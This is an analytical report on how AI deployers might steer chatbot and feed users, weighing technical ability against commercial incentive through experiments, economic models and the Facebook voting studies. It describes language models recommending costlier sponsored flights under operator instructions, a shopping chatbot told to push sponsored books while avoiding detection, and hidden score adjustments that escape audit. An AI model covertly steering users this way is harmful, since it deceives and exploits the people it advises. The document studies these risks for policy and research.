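# When AI Companies Steer Their Users: Technical Ability and Incentive Compared

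## What counts as steering, and how ability and incentive can be told apart

AI companies control the behavior of the chatbots, feeds and assistants that help people decide what to buy, what to read and what to think. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 measurement in which requests for product and service recommendations made up roughly 2% of ChatGPT conversations. Companies can use this control for their own ends, and there are two competing explanations of when they will. One, based on technical ability, is that a company that can influence its users eventually will. The other, based on incentive, is that a company influences its users when it expects to gain more than it loses.

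In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants. A customer named two cities and a date, and the model found two flights that differed mainly in price. One cost nearly twice as much as the other, and only that one earned the booking company a commission. The researchers asked each model to prioritise the sponsoring airlines in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which users usually do not see. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to favour only the customer or only the company, many models shifted accordingly.

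So a few lines of text can make an AI adviser act like a salesman. But the researchers wrote those lines themselves, in a simulation. They showed that a booking company could do this, but not whether any does.

### The terms

Steering means shaping what users see or are told so that they choose or believe what the steering party prefers. Economists use the word similarly. *Steering Fallible Consumers* (Heidhues, Köster and Kőszegi, 2023) studies online intermediaries that direct a consumer toward products she is likely to buy. It finds that steering typically harms her when the intermediary has good information about her mistakes. A platform that knows her tastes may instead save her time, so steering is not bad by definition.

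Steering also need not take the form of a recommendation. Suppose a shopping assistant earns more on one laptop, which has an excellent battery. The assistant can ask the customer how much battery life matters and never ask about weight. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this with synthetic shoppers. The component that makes the final recommendation receives no sponsorship information and follows the evidence faithfully, but it can still pick a product that suits the customer worse. A chatbot can also create demand and then serve it. In an example from *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a user is planning a weekend close to home. The chatbot dwells on the unreliable weather, mentions better places a short flight away, and sends the user to an affiliated travel agent.

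Persuasion is the broad term for trying to change what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes rational persuasion as being open about the goal and offering facts and reasons that the other person can weigh. Manipulation bypasses that weighing, though philosophers disagree about how. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) holds that manipulation is hidden, meaning that the target is unaware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applies this idea to AI, defining manipulation as covert steering toward an objective that the user cannot see. But some familiar kinds of manipulation are visible. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) gives nagging, peer pressure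 and guilt trips as examples. A chatbot that begs a lonely user to stay a little longer is also playing on a weakness openly.

This report defines manipulation broadly, as steering that works by deceiving users, exploiting their weaknesses or hiding its purpose. A labelled advertisement for a more expensive flight is steering but not manipulation. Recommending the same flight as impartial advice, without disclosing the commission, is manipulation even if every stated fact about the flight is true.

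In this report, a deployer is a company that offers an AI system to users and controls its instructions, training goals and interface. The EU's AI Act defines the roles differently. Under its definitions, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces, a "provider" develops a system and markets it under its own name, while a "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. This report therefore calls OpenAI the deployer of ChatGPT, although the Act would call it a provider. A travel company that builds its assistant on someone else's model is also a deployer here, even though it controls the instructions and not the training.

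Ability is the demonstrated technical power to steer users with a given system. Demonstrating it requires evidence of an effect on people, because a model can use manipulative tactics without changing what anyone believes or does. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India, comparing conversations with a Gemini model against static information cards on public policy, finance and health. The model used manipulative tactics when instructed to, and it changed participants' beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used these tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. Counting manipulative tactics in transcripts is therefore a poor measure of ability. It is an even worse measure of a company's conduct, since the experimenters chose the model's goals in these studies.

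Incentive is what a deployer expects to gain from steering, in money or otherwise, minus what it expects to lose. AI researchers also apply the word to AI systems themselves. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats a system as having an incentive to do whatever raises its reward during training. The system's incentive can differ from the deployer's. For example, training may reward flattery that damages the deployer's reputation.

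### Whose preference is it?

A chatbot may keep recommending one brand of camera because its deployer wants it to, because the manufacturer doctored web pages that the chatbot retrieved, or because it learned a preference for the brand from its training data. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) separate paid advertising and a platform's favouring of its own products from interference by third parties without the platform's cooperation. They cite an experiment in which manipulated web content made Bing two and a half times as likely to recommend a target product. This result concerns Bing's exposure to outside manipulation and is not evidence about Microsoft's intentions, so such misuse falls outside the comparison of ability and incentive.

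Unintended bias is harder to exclude. Carroll and colleagues describe a video recommender that is trained to increase engagement and could learn to draw people into long series, which they keep watching because they have already spent hours on them. This could happen without anyone at the company planning it, but the company chose the reward and collects the advertising revenue. If its staff discover the effect and leave it in place because the usage figures look good, it seems fair to count what follows as steering by the company. Until they discover it, the effect is a side effect, so the relevant evidence is what the company knew and when.

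### Stating both explanations so that they can fail

*Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), an essay on Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, uses a medical example to argue for looking at incentives. An AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or the practice's managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. The technology is the same in both cases, and the market determines which one happens.

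The incentive explanation predicts that deployers with the same ability to steer should behave differently, depending on what each stands to gain and lose. An assistant that compares many brands and earns nothing extra from any of them should be fairly neutral. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) describes a general-purpose assistant in this position, with no reason to favour one merchant's revenue. The explanation would be in doubt if assistants with nothing to gain steered as much as those that depend on commissions, or if a heavy new penalty did not change deployers' behaviour.

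The ability explanation instead predicts that steering will appear soon after it becomes possible, across companies with different business models and for purposes from shopping to politics. Evidence against it would be a long-lasting pattern in which capable companies steer users in some settings but not in others. Chatbot advertising already seems to fit this explanation poorly, since Qiu and Mei found that, as of May 2026, the major documented systems kept advertisements visibly separate from answers. However, they were describing the companies' own documentation, which is weaker evidence than observed behaviour.

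The two explanations are not fully independent. Steering requires ability, so both predict that incapable systems won't steer. Ability can also create incentive, which is the best argument for the ability explanation. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system with little power over people has little to gain from trying to change them, whereas a system that can influence people easily will often have reason to. They write about rewards in training, but the point also applies to companies, because better technology lowers the cost of steering and so raises its net return. Someone who favors the incentive explanation can accept all of this. The remaining disagreement is whether conduct still varies with gain and risk when ability is the same.

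If we infer a company's incentive from its conduct, the incentive explanation will fit any evidence, because we can always conclude that steering was profitable if the company did it and too risky if it didn't. Estimates of gain and risk therefore have to come from other sources, such as prices, revenue models and legal exposure, and we have to make them before looking at what the company did.

### Which comparisons are informative

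If a company was able to steer its users, stood to gain from it and did so, ability and incentive explain its behavior equally well. Much of the public discussion is about such cases. Useful evidence comes from comparing cases where the incentive differs but the ability is the same.

One way to tell ability and incentive apart is to compare companies that use similar technology but make money differently, such as a chatbot company funded by subscriptions and one funded by advertising. If only ability matters, their chatbots should steer users to about the same degree. The comparison is imperfect because companies also differ in size, management and the laws that apply to them.

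Comparing purposes within a single company avoids most of the differences between companies. A company might bias its AI's product advice because it earns commission on sales, but not its answers about elections, because doing so would mostly bring trouble. This would suggest that incentive explains the difference, provided the company could steer users in both cases. Ability depends on the task, and getting someone to choose a different flight may be far easier than changing their vote.

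The clearest way to tell ability and incentive apart is to compare one company's steering before and after a penalty. A fine or a court order immediately changes the company's risk without changing its engineers or tools, so a loss of ability cannot explain a drop in steering. But if only visible steering drops, the company may have stopped or may have found a less visible method.

Conversely, if a company's commissions stay the same while a new technology suddenly makes steering easy, a quick rise in steering shows that the company had previously lacked the ability.

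### Steering that nobody sees

In 2017 an Australian newspaper published internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used the information to target ads at them but, as Susser and colleagues observe, did not deny that it could. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company that is able to steer its users has chosen not to or has done so undetected.

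The number of companies publicly known to steer their users is not enough to tell us how many do. The share known to steer equals the share that steer multiplied by the chance that users, auditors, leakers or courts make the practice public. Suppose the public learns of steering at 5 companies in 100. If a steering company has a one in four chance of discovery, 20 of the 100 steer and the other 80 do not. If the chance is one in twenty, all 100 steer.

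The missing cases are also not a random sample. A company that is unlikely to be caught risks less by steering, so if incentives explain steering, it should be most common where outsiders see least. The lack of known cases in those places is therefore weak evidence for either side. Concealment is also easy to request. For one condition of the experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), the researchers told the shopping chatbot to push sponsored books while "avoiding detection from users".

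Outsiders who go looking run into several obstacles. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

influence = P(the assistant recommends the product, with the intervention) − P(the assistant recommends it, without the intervention)

The deployer can measure both terms, but a user or an outside auditor sees only the answers the deployer serves and has to guess what the assistant would otherwise have recommended.

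That guess is difficult because the answers are so unstable. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent 117 real shopping questions three times each to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI summaries in Google Search. They scored each pair of answers by dividing the number of products common to both by the number of different products in the two together, so identical lists score 1. Repeated ChatGPT answers scored 0.178 on average, so they differed from each other about as much as they differed from Google's summaries. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the method counts two names for the same phone as two products. A modest commercial bias could go unnoticed amid that variation unless someone collected a great many answers. Testing through the programming interface that companies sell to developers is far more convenient, but it can't replace testing the consumer version. For identical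 questions sent a fraction of a second apart, that interface and the consumer version of ChatGPT had only 12% of their displayed source sites in common.

Even when an auditor has firmly established that a chatbot's answers are tilted, the answers alone cannot show what caused the tilt or whether the company intended it. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, gives a short proof. Suppose a model would name brand A 30% of the time and brand B 70%, but the deployer prefers 60% and 40%. A language model picks its words by score, and software between the model and the user can adjust the scores. To each brand's score, the software adds the logarithm of the wanted probability divided by the original one, which is log(60/30) for A and log(40/70) for B. The answers users see then name A exactly 60% of the time and B 40%. Another company's model might have learned the same split from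 its training data, with no adjustment. Because both systems name the brands at the same rates, no number of answers can distinguish them. Camargo's argument is purely theoretical, and he does not claim that any company adjusts scores this way.

Users' suspicions are weak evidence of steering. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) reports rampant speculation among ChatGPT users who believe they have spotted paid placements in its answers. Some of them may be right, but a person who sees the same brand twice in a week cannot tell whether a sponsor paid for it, the model tends to mention that brand, or it happened by chance.

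Better evidence usually has to come from inside the company, and companies seldom volunteer it. Carroll and colleagues note that studying a deployed recommender generally requires the operator's permission, which operators rarely give because the results might embarrass them. Lawsuits and leaks get around this, and regulation may too. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits and data access for researchers. If scrutiny rises suddenly for reasons unrelated to a company's conduct, and discoveries jump, then the earlier lack of discoveries was partly due to concealment. Where scrutiny has been light, one can say only that nobody has found steering. A company's denial is slight further evidence that it isn't steering, mainly because a false public promise creates legal exposure.

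### Four questions for any case

1. Could the company steer? The best evidence is a measured effect on users of the system in question, or of one very like it, for the purpose in question.
2. What would it gain? Commissions and advertising revenue count, and so do longer use, favourable regulation and an owner's political satisfaction.
3. What would it risk? This covers fines, lawsuits and departing users, each weighted by the chance of discovery.
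4. What did it do? Court records and internal documents carry the most weight here, then repeated audits of the product that consumers actually use, and users' impressions a long way behind.

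## When steering pays: economic models of platforms and advisers

A company that steers its users profits now but risks losing profits later. Economists studied the same problem in the 1980s, in markets for goods whose quality buyers cannot check before paying. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argued that a seller keeps its promises if cheating would cost it more in future profits than it saves today. The seller therefore has to earn a margin above cost, or it has no future profits to lose. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, treated this margin as the return on what the seller spent building its reputation. By the same reasoning, steering pays when a company earns more from it now than it expects to lose in future profits.

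### The profit condition

Suppose a company decides each year whether to steer its users. Five quantities matter:

- g is the extra profit it makes in a year of steering.
- d is the chance of discovery in that year, meaning that the steering becomes publicly known.
- F is the fine it pays on discovery.
- L is the profit it loses in every later year, because users leave or stop trusting its advice.
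- δ is the discount factor, the value today of one dollar of profit a year from now.

A loss of L in every year from next year on is worth δL + δ²L + δ³L and so on, which adds up to δL/(1−δ). Discovery therefore costs F + δL/(1−δ), and it happens with probability d. Steering pays when

g > d[F + δL/(1−δ)]

This compares the gains and losses from a single year of steering, but a company that steers will probably continue until someone finds out. Let V be the total value of doing so, compared with never steering. The company gets this year's net gain and, if nobody discovers the steering, faces the same situation again next year:

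V = g − d[F + δL/(1−δ)] + δ(1−d)V

Solving for V gives the net gain divided by 1 − δ(1−d). The divisor is always positive, so V is positive exactly when the one-year condition holds.

If g = 3, L = 10, δ = 0.9 and there is no fine, discovery costs the company 0.9 × 10/0.1 = 90, and steering pays as long as the yearly chance of discovery is below 3/90, or about 3.3%. At 2%, the company expects to lose 1.8 a year and gain 3, so it steers. A fine of 100 raises the expected loss to 3.8 and makes steering unprofitable. The table shows how easily better technology can make it profitable again.

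| Situation | g | d | F | Expected loss | Does steering pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 3 | 2% | 0 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Fine of 100 | 3 | 2% | 100 | 3.8 | No |
| Same fine, better concealment | 3 | 1% | 100 | 1.9 | Yes |
| Same fine, more persuasive system | 4 | 2% | 100 | 3.8 | Yes |

A more capable system can make steering profitable even if the company's business model stays the same. It may persuade more people, which raises g, or leave fewer traces, which lowers d. But a company with g = 0 has no reason to steer, however persuasive its system is.

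Concealment is particularly hard for regulators to offset. The smallest fine that removes the profit from steering is g/d − δL/(1−δ). With the numbers above, this fine is 60 when the chance of discovery is 2%, 210 when it is 1% and 510 when it is 0.5%.

A less patient company has more reason to steer. If it badly needs cash and values next year's dollar at only 80 cents, the same lost profits are worth 40 instead of 90, and steering is profitable as long as the chance of discovery is below 7.5%. Users with short memories have a similar effect. If they forgive the company after three years, the loss is worth about 24 at the original discount rate, and the threshold is about 12%.

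A company also chooses how hard to steer, which a yes-or-no condition leaves out. Suppose that steering at full strength earns 3 a year with a 5% chance of discovery, and that the gain rises in proportion to strength while the chance of discovery rises with its square. Without a fine, steering at full strength loses money, since the expected loss is 4.5. At a third of full strength, the gain is 1 and the expected loss is 0.5. We should therefore expect some companies to steer mildly when steering at full strength would lose them money.

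### Sending users to the wrong store first

The condition takes g as given, but users may respond to bad advice by staying away even if no scandal breaks. In *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, Hagiu and Jullien (2007) work out what an intermediary gains from what they call search diversion when users respond this way. Search diversion means making people search more than they would like, as supermarkets do when they put milk and bread at the back of the store.

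In the basic model, an intermediary knows which of two stores each consumer prefers and earns a fee for every store visit. It chooses how often to send people to their preferred store first. Someone sent to the wrong store visits it and then goes on to the right one, so the intermediary collects two fees. But consumers know how reliable the directions are, and those who find visits most burdensome stop using the service.

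A small example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. One hundred consumers have costs per visit spread evenly between 0 and 1. A visit to the preferred store is worth 0.8 to them, and a visit to the other store is worth 0.2. The preferred store pays the intermediary 1 per visit, and the other store pays 2.

With accurate directions, the 80 consumers whose visit costs are below 0.8 use the service. Twenty of them have costs so low that they visit both stores anyway and bring in 3 each. The other 60 visit only their preferred store and bring in 1 each, so the two groups together bring in 120.

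Now the intermediary sends half the consumers to the wrong store first. Only 60 people still find the service worthwhile. The 20 with low costs again bring in 60. The remaining 40 all reach their preferred store, bringing in 40, and half of them visit the other store first, bringing in another 40. The intermediary has lost a quarter of its visitors, but its revenue has risen from 120 to 140.

If we swap the two fees, so that the preferred store pays 2 and the other store pays 1, accurate directions bring in 180 and diversion only 160. The intermediary has the same knowledge and the same power over consumers in both cases, so only its incentive to divert them has changed.

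The result depends on consumers knowing how reliable the directions are. Hagiu and Jullien point out that if consumers could not observe this, the intermediary would always gain by diverting a few more of them after they arrived. Rational consumers would foresee this, so the intermediary could not sustain advice better than a coin toss. An intermediary therefore benefits from being able to commit publicly to a standard of accuracy, though a promise that outsiders cannot check does little to solve the problem.

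Hagiu and Jullien's sequel, *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation, and Platform Competition*, finds that platforms that charge consumers for access have a weaker incentive to divert them, because a platform also loses the access fee when a consumer leaves. For chatbots, this suggests that a paid subscription should come with less commercial steering than a free version of the same system, provided the deployer does not also earn commission from its subscribers.

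### Advisers that own one of the sellers

Some intermediaries own one of the products they recommend. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison-shopping service. In *A Model of Biased Intermediation*, de Cornière and Taylor (2019) find that the effects of such bias on users depend on how the sellers compete.

Their model has two sellers and an intermediary that owns one of them. Some consumers know both products and choose for themselves, while the rest follow the intermediary's advice. The intermediary sends consumers who follow its advice to its own seller when they would be slightly better off with the rival. These consumers are the easiest to redirect because they are nearly indifferent between the two.

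If the sellers compete mainly on price, the favoured seller raises its price because it now has customers it did not have to win. The rival has fewer customers and offers a better deal. De Cornière and Taylor call this case conflict because a seller earns more per customer by giving each customer less. Bias always harms consumers in this case because it sends more of them to the product that suits them less and also makes that product a worse deal.

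Free services funded by advertising often compete on quality rather than price. A guaranteed audience makes each improvement more valuable to the favoured seller, so that seller invests more and its rival invests less. De Cornière and Taylor call this congruence. Consumers may even gain from the bias if quality is cheap enough to provide and they don't mind a poor match much. A chatbot that earns commission on laptops seems closer to conflict, and one that promotes its deployer's own free map service seems closer to congruence.

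The amount of bias depends on what users believe. If they think the advice is impartial, the intermediary biases it as much as possible and sends every uninformed consumer to its own seller. If a disclosure rule makes them aware of the bias, advice under price competition is still biased, but less than fully. Users follow slightly biased advice because it still helps them judge which product suits them, but they would do the opposite of what a completely biased adviser recommended. Under congruence, disclosure may change nothing, because the favoured product really is better and users have good reason to follow even the most biased advice.

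The rival seller cannot afford to pay the intermediary to stop the bias. Bias raises the two sellers' combined profit, so the rival loses less than the intermediary's side gains.

Crude remedies can make matters worse. De Cornière and Taylor consider a neutrality rule that forces the intermediary to send half of the uninformed consumers to each seller. The rule ends the mismatching, but because each seller is sure of its half, the sellers compete only for the informed consumers. Their offers get worse, and consumers lose overall. In *Inflated Recommendations*, Peitz and Sobolev (2024) study a firm that recommends its product even to some consumers who should not buy it. They find that banning such recommendations can raise or lower welfare.

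### What users learn from the top position

A product is more likely to sell if it is the first option a user sees. The user may also learn something from its position if she knows how the platform decides what comes first. Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr (2026), in *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation*, study the two effects together and find that telling users how the algorithm works can help or harm them.

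A platform sells product B, which the consumer already knows, and product A, which is new and may suit her better than B or much worse. The platform can tell from its data whether A suits her, and it earns a higher commission on A. It designs an algorithm that decides which product she sees first. Some consumers, the captives, find further search too much effort and buy whatever they see first. Others, the searchers, can look at the second product with moderate effort. Looking at A sometimes reveals whether it suits the consumer, but otherwise reveals nothing.

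In an example that satisfies the model's conditions, B is worth 0.5 to the consumer, and A is worth 1 if it fits and 0 if it does not. One consumer in five is a captive, further search costs a searcher 0.2, and looking at A reveals its fit half the time.

A searcher who sees A first and learns nothing can buy it or pay 0.2 to get B, which leaves her with 0.3. She buys A if she thinks it has at least a 30% chance of fitting. If she sees B first, she already has 0.5, so she looks at A only if she thinks it has at least a 60% chance of fitting.

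When the algorithm is opaque, the consumer does not know how the platform orders the products. The platform profits most by always putting A first, so she learns nothing from its position. Suppose she starts out believing there is a 20% chance that A fits. All the captives buy A, as do the searchers who discover that it fits, and A accounts for 28% of sales.

That outcome is not guaranteed when consumers start out more optimistic about A. If they come to see the top position as a bad sign, that suspicion can be self-sustaining, and the platform earns less. The platform may therefore welcome an informal norm against using personal data to order products. Consumers who believe in the norm infer nothing from the order, so the platform can keep putting the profitable product first.

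When the algorithm is transparent, the consumer understands the ranking rule, so the platform can use the order to persuade her. If she again starts with a 20% belief that A fits her, the platform's best rule is to put A first whenever it fits and in 58% of the cases where it does not. Seeing A first then raises her belief to 30%, just enough to stop her from searching further. If she sees B first, she knows that B is the better product. A's share of sales rises from 28% to 48%.

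Consumers gain as well. A captive's expected value rises from 0.20 to 0.37, and a searcher's value after search costs rises from 0.37 to 0.44. The gain comes entirely from cases where the platform puts B first, which it never did under the opaque algorithm.

The outcome is different if consumers start out very sceptical, believing that A has only a 6% chance of fitting. The platform could raise that belief to 30% only by putting A first in one visit out of five, and it would lose its captive customers in the other four. It does better by reversing the signal. It then puts A first in 90% of visits, all of them cases where A does not fit. In the other 10% it puts B first, and A has a 60% chance of fitting, so searchers go on to A.

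Captives cannot. They buy A when it is worthless to them and B when A would probably have been better, so their expected value falls from 0.06 to 0.05. Searchers lose very slightly with these numbers, but they would gain if looking at A revealed its fit less often, because the hint would then be worth more to them. If consumers start with a belief of 30% or more, the platform puts A first and transparency changes nothing.

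If the platform can also send a separate recommendation, and the consumer understands how it chooses that too, the platform goes back to putting A first every time and uses the recommendation to persuade. With the 20% starting belief, A's share of sales rises to 55%, and consumers are only as well off as they were under the opaque algorithm. Boleslavsky and colleagues suggest requiring platforms to make whatever they recommend easy to inspect and buy. A chatbot deployer could similarly separate its recommendation from the product that is easiest to buy, by writing balanced advice and placing a purchase button for a different product beneath it.

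Boleslavsky and colleagues also let the sellers choose their commissions. When the top position becomes more persuasive, sellers offer more for favourable treatment. This is another way for ability to create incentive, since better steering technology can bring in the commissions that make steering worthwhile.

### When the platform knows more than users realise

Most of these models assume that consumers reason well about the platform's motives. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, users learn sensibly from their own experience but do not realise how much the platform has learned from other people like them.

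The model depends on "glossiness," the features that make a poor product seem good for a while, such as a mobile game's beautiful graphics and easy early wins. A user who tries an ordinary bad product soon learns that it is bad, but a user who tries a glossy one learns this only after the gloss wears off. The platform can use data on similar users to tell in advance which products are glossy.

Suppose a user thinks a product is 50% likely to be good, and that half of all bad products are glossy. As time passes without bad news, she rules out the possibility that the product is bad and not glossy, and her belief that it is good climbs towards 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 67%. In the model, the platform has known from the start that the product is bad, but it charges her exactly what she believes the product is worth, so the price rises with her belief.

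The platform can charge more and more for a glossy product as the user's confidence grows, but the gloss eventually wears off, and the price drops to zero when the bad news comes. The same company with the same technology can therefore help or harm the user, depending on how long the gloss lasts. If it fades quickly, the platform does better by directing her to products that are more likely to be good, and its superior information benefits her. If it lasts, the platform pushes the bad product, and she is worse off than if the platform had never had the data. In that case, once there are enough products, adding more harms her further because the platform is more likely to find a glossy one to offer.

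Acemoglu and colleagues note that fully rational users could stop this by treating any departure from the most promising product as a sign of manipulation. The platform would then be unable to use what it knows. The harm therefore depends on users not suspecting manipulation. In the terms of the profit condition, L is zero, because when the bad news eventually arrives, the user blames the product and the platform can offer her another one.

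### Does competition discipline steering?

L is large when a steered user can easily switch to a better assistant. If every assistant steers, she has no better option and L is small. With L = 1 instead of 10 in the earlier example, discovery costs only 9, and if there is no fine, steering pays until the yearly chance of discovery reaches 33%. The effect of competition therefore depends on whether an honest rival can attract users.

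Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, give a reason why it may not. They study hidden charges, such as expensive cartridges for a cheap printer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a printer costs 100 to make. Half of the buyers are naive and later overpay by 60 for ink. The other half avoid this by spending effort worth 10 to find cheap ink. The hidden profit averages 30 per buyer, so competition lowers the printer's price to 70. Naive buyers then pay 130 in total, and informed buyers pay 80, counting their effort.

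An honest rival that sells ink at cost has to charge 100 for its printer. If it advertises that the other company overcharges for ink, a naive buyer who understands the advertisement will buy the other company's printer for 70 and look for cheap ink, because that costs her only 80 in total. The honest company pays for the advertisement but doesn't win the customer, so no company has a reason to reveal the hidden charge, even though competition is intense.

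Something similar could happen with a free chatbot funded by commissions. A subscription rival might expose the bias, but users might then keep the free assistant and check its suggestions elsewhere. This argument holds only if informed users can easily avoid being steered. Cheap ink is easy to recognise, whereas a user who knows that her assistant is biased may still be unable to tell which of its answers to discount. If checking is hard enough, users have a reason to pay for the honest company's assistant.

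Software that compares platforms for the user might do the checking. In *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026), each user has an agent that asks several competing platforms for recommendations. The platforms cannot change what their products are worth, but they can exaggerate it. For a product worth 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an honest platform reports 0.5 and one that exaggerates fully reports 1.

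If the agents take these reports at face value, every platform reporting 1, the maximum, is an equilibrium. A platform that reported less while its rivals reported 1 would be chosen less often, so none gains by being honest alone. The reports then carry no information, and the agent in effect picks at random, so the user gets average value despite having access to every product on the market.

Zheng and colleagues study a remedy in which each agent tracks how much each platform exaggerates. After the user tries a product, the agent compares the product's actual value with the platform's report and moves its correction for that platform part of the way towards the gap. Suppose a platform always reports 1 for products worth 0.5, and the agent moves a fifth of the way each time. The agent discounts the platform's reports by 0.1 after one purchase and by about 0.34 after five. The discount approaches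 0.5, at which point the agent values the products correctly. This works even if the platform never becomes honest, as long as it exaggerates by a fairly steady amount.

But the agent learns only about the platform it has just used, so the number of purchases that guarantees a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms. While the agent is still learning, users can do worse than if they had stayed with one platform. In simulations with 128 artificial users and platforms that adapted their exaggeration, users who relied on uncorrected reports did worse on average than those who stayed put. With tracking, users did worse than those who stayed put after 64 rounds but better by an average of 0.048 on the 0-to-1 scale after 4,096, though about a third still did worse at the end. In a second simulation, based on Amazon product data, tracking again improved on uncorrected reports but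 did not produce a clear gain over staying with the original platform.

A person who buys a laptop every four years will never give her agent enough feedback to judge laptop recommendations. Pooling the experience of many users would help, but whoever ran the pool could then steer those users.

### How well the assumptions fit chatbots

The assumption that order matters fits chatbots well. A typical answer names a few products and describes one of them first, and many people will act on it without looking further. Asking for an alternative takes almost no effort, but the same adviser describes that product too. In the model of Boleslavsky and colleagues, a searcher who looks at product A sees reviews and descriptions that the platform does not distort. A chatbot user has to leave the conversation to escape the steering, which takes more effort than asking for another product.

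It is harder to settle how aware users are of steering. Hagiu and Jullien assume rational consumers who know how often the intermediary misdirects them, which is a strong assumption for systems whose answers to the same question change from one attempt to the next. The unsuspecting users in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues seem closer to current chatbot users. In a shopping experiment with 265 participants, Zac and Gal found that users neither noticed a chatbot's steering nor penalised it. Even so, d is not zero, because a leak or a lawsuit can still expose the steering.

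Transparency as economists model it may not be possible for chatbots, because it requires users to understand the rule behind a recommendation well enough to draw the right conclusion from it. A shop can explain that it ranks products by price and sales, but a language model's recommendation depends on its training, the system prompt and the conversation so far, and the deployer itself may not be able to state a rule. The deployer can at least disclose its commissions and its instructions to the model, so that users know the likely direction of the bias.

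The models also assume that the platform earns more on one product than on another, which is not true of a chatbot that earns nothing from what its users buy. They offer even less insight into political gains, which the profit condition can include but which have no listed price.

The profit condition assumes that the company is a single patient decision-maker, but a product manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's revenue may act as though δ were much lower than the shareholders would want. It also assumes that the company knows d. Executives who have never seen a competitor caught may estimate d at zero, and one well-publicised case can suddenly raise everyone's estimate without any change in the technology or the law.

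## Facebook, YouTube and X: what feed operators did with their influence

For most of the 2010s, executives running social media feeds had little reason to expect punishment for steering their users. They controlled what hundreds of millions of people saw each day, and their advertising revenue rose with the time people spent on the feeds. Leaks, lawsuits and published experiments have since revealed much about how they used that control.

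### How a feed chooses

A large platform has far more posts or videos than any user could look at. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe the usual two steps: the system retrieves a manageable set of candidates, then ranks them with a scoring model. In engagement ranking, the score depends on how likely the user is to respond. The system estimates the probability of each kind of response from her past behaviour, multiplies it by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

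score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(emoji reaction) + w₃ × P(comment) + …

Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of giving it an emoji reaction, such as a heart or an angry face. For an angry political post, the chances are 6% and 5%. If both responses count equally, the photo scores 0.21 and the political post 0.11. If a reaction counts five times as much as a like, the scores become 0.25 and 0.31, and the political post ranks first. Changing that one number shows more political posts to this user and everyone like her, even if nobody at the company was thinking about politics.

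An operator can also raise the score of particular posts directly, but this can change users' behaviour in a direction the operator did not predict. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a randomised experiment on a short-video platform that wanted users to stop watching and go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities telling viewers to get some rest. Among users who received the boost, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Many of them apparently liked celebrity videos more than the recommender had estimated. It learned this from their responses, and their usage stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

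### How large the measured effects are

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, about 60 million American adults saw a message at the top of their Facebook feeds encouraging them to vote. It included a button for telling friends "I Voted" and pictures of friends who had already clicked it. About 611,000 users saw the message without the pictures, and another 613,000 saw no message. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) matched 6.3 million of these users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among those who saw their friends' faces than among those who saw no message, while the message without faces had no measurable effect.

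Bond and colleagues estimate that the message brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their close friends. The direct effect is quite uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 0.06 to 0.72 points. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a repeat of the experiment from the 2012 presidential election. The effect was 0.24 points after adjusting for past voting, but too noisy to distinguish from zero before the adjustment. The paper estimates a total of 270,000 extra votes.

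Neither message favoured a party. To help one candidate, Facebook would have had to show the message mainly to that candidate's supporters, a tactic that the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain called digital gerrymandering in 2014. George W. Bush won the presidency in 2000 by winning Florida by 537 votes. If the message had an effect of 0.39 points, showing it only to about 140,000 of Al Gore's supporters there would have made up the difference. Facebook would also have needed to know in advance that Florida would be so close.

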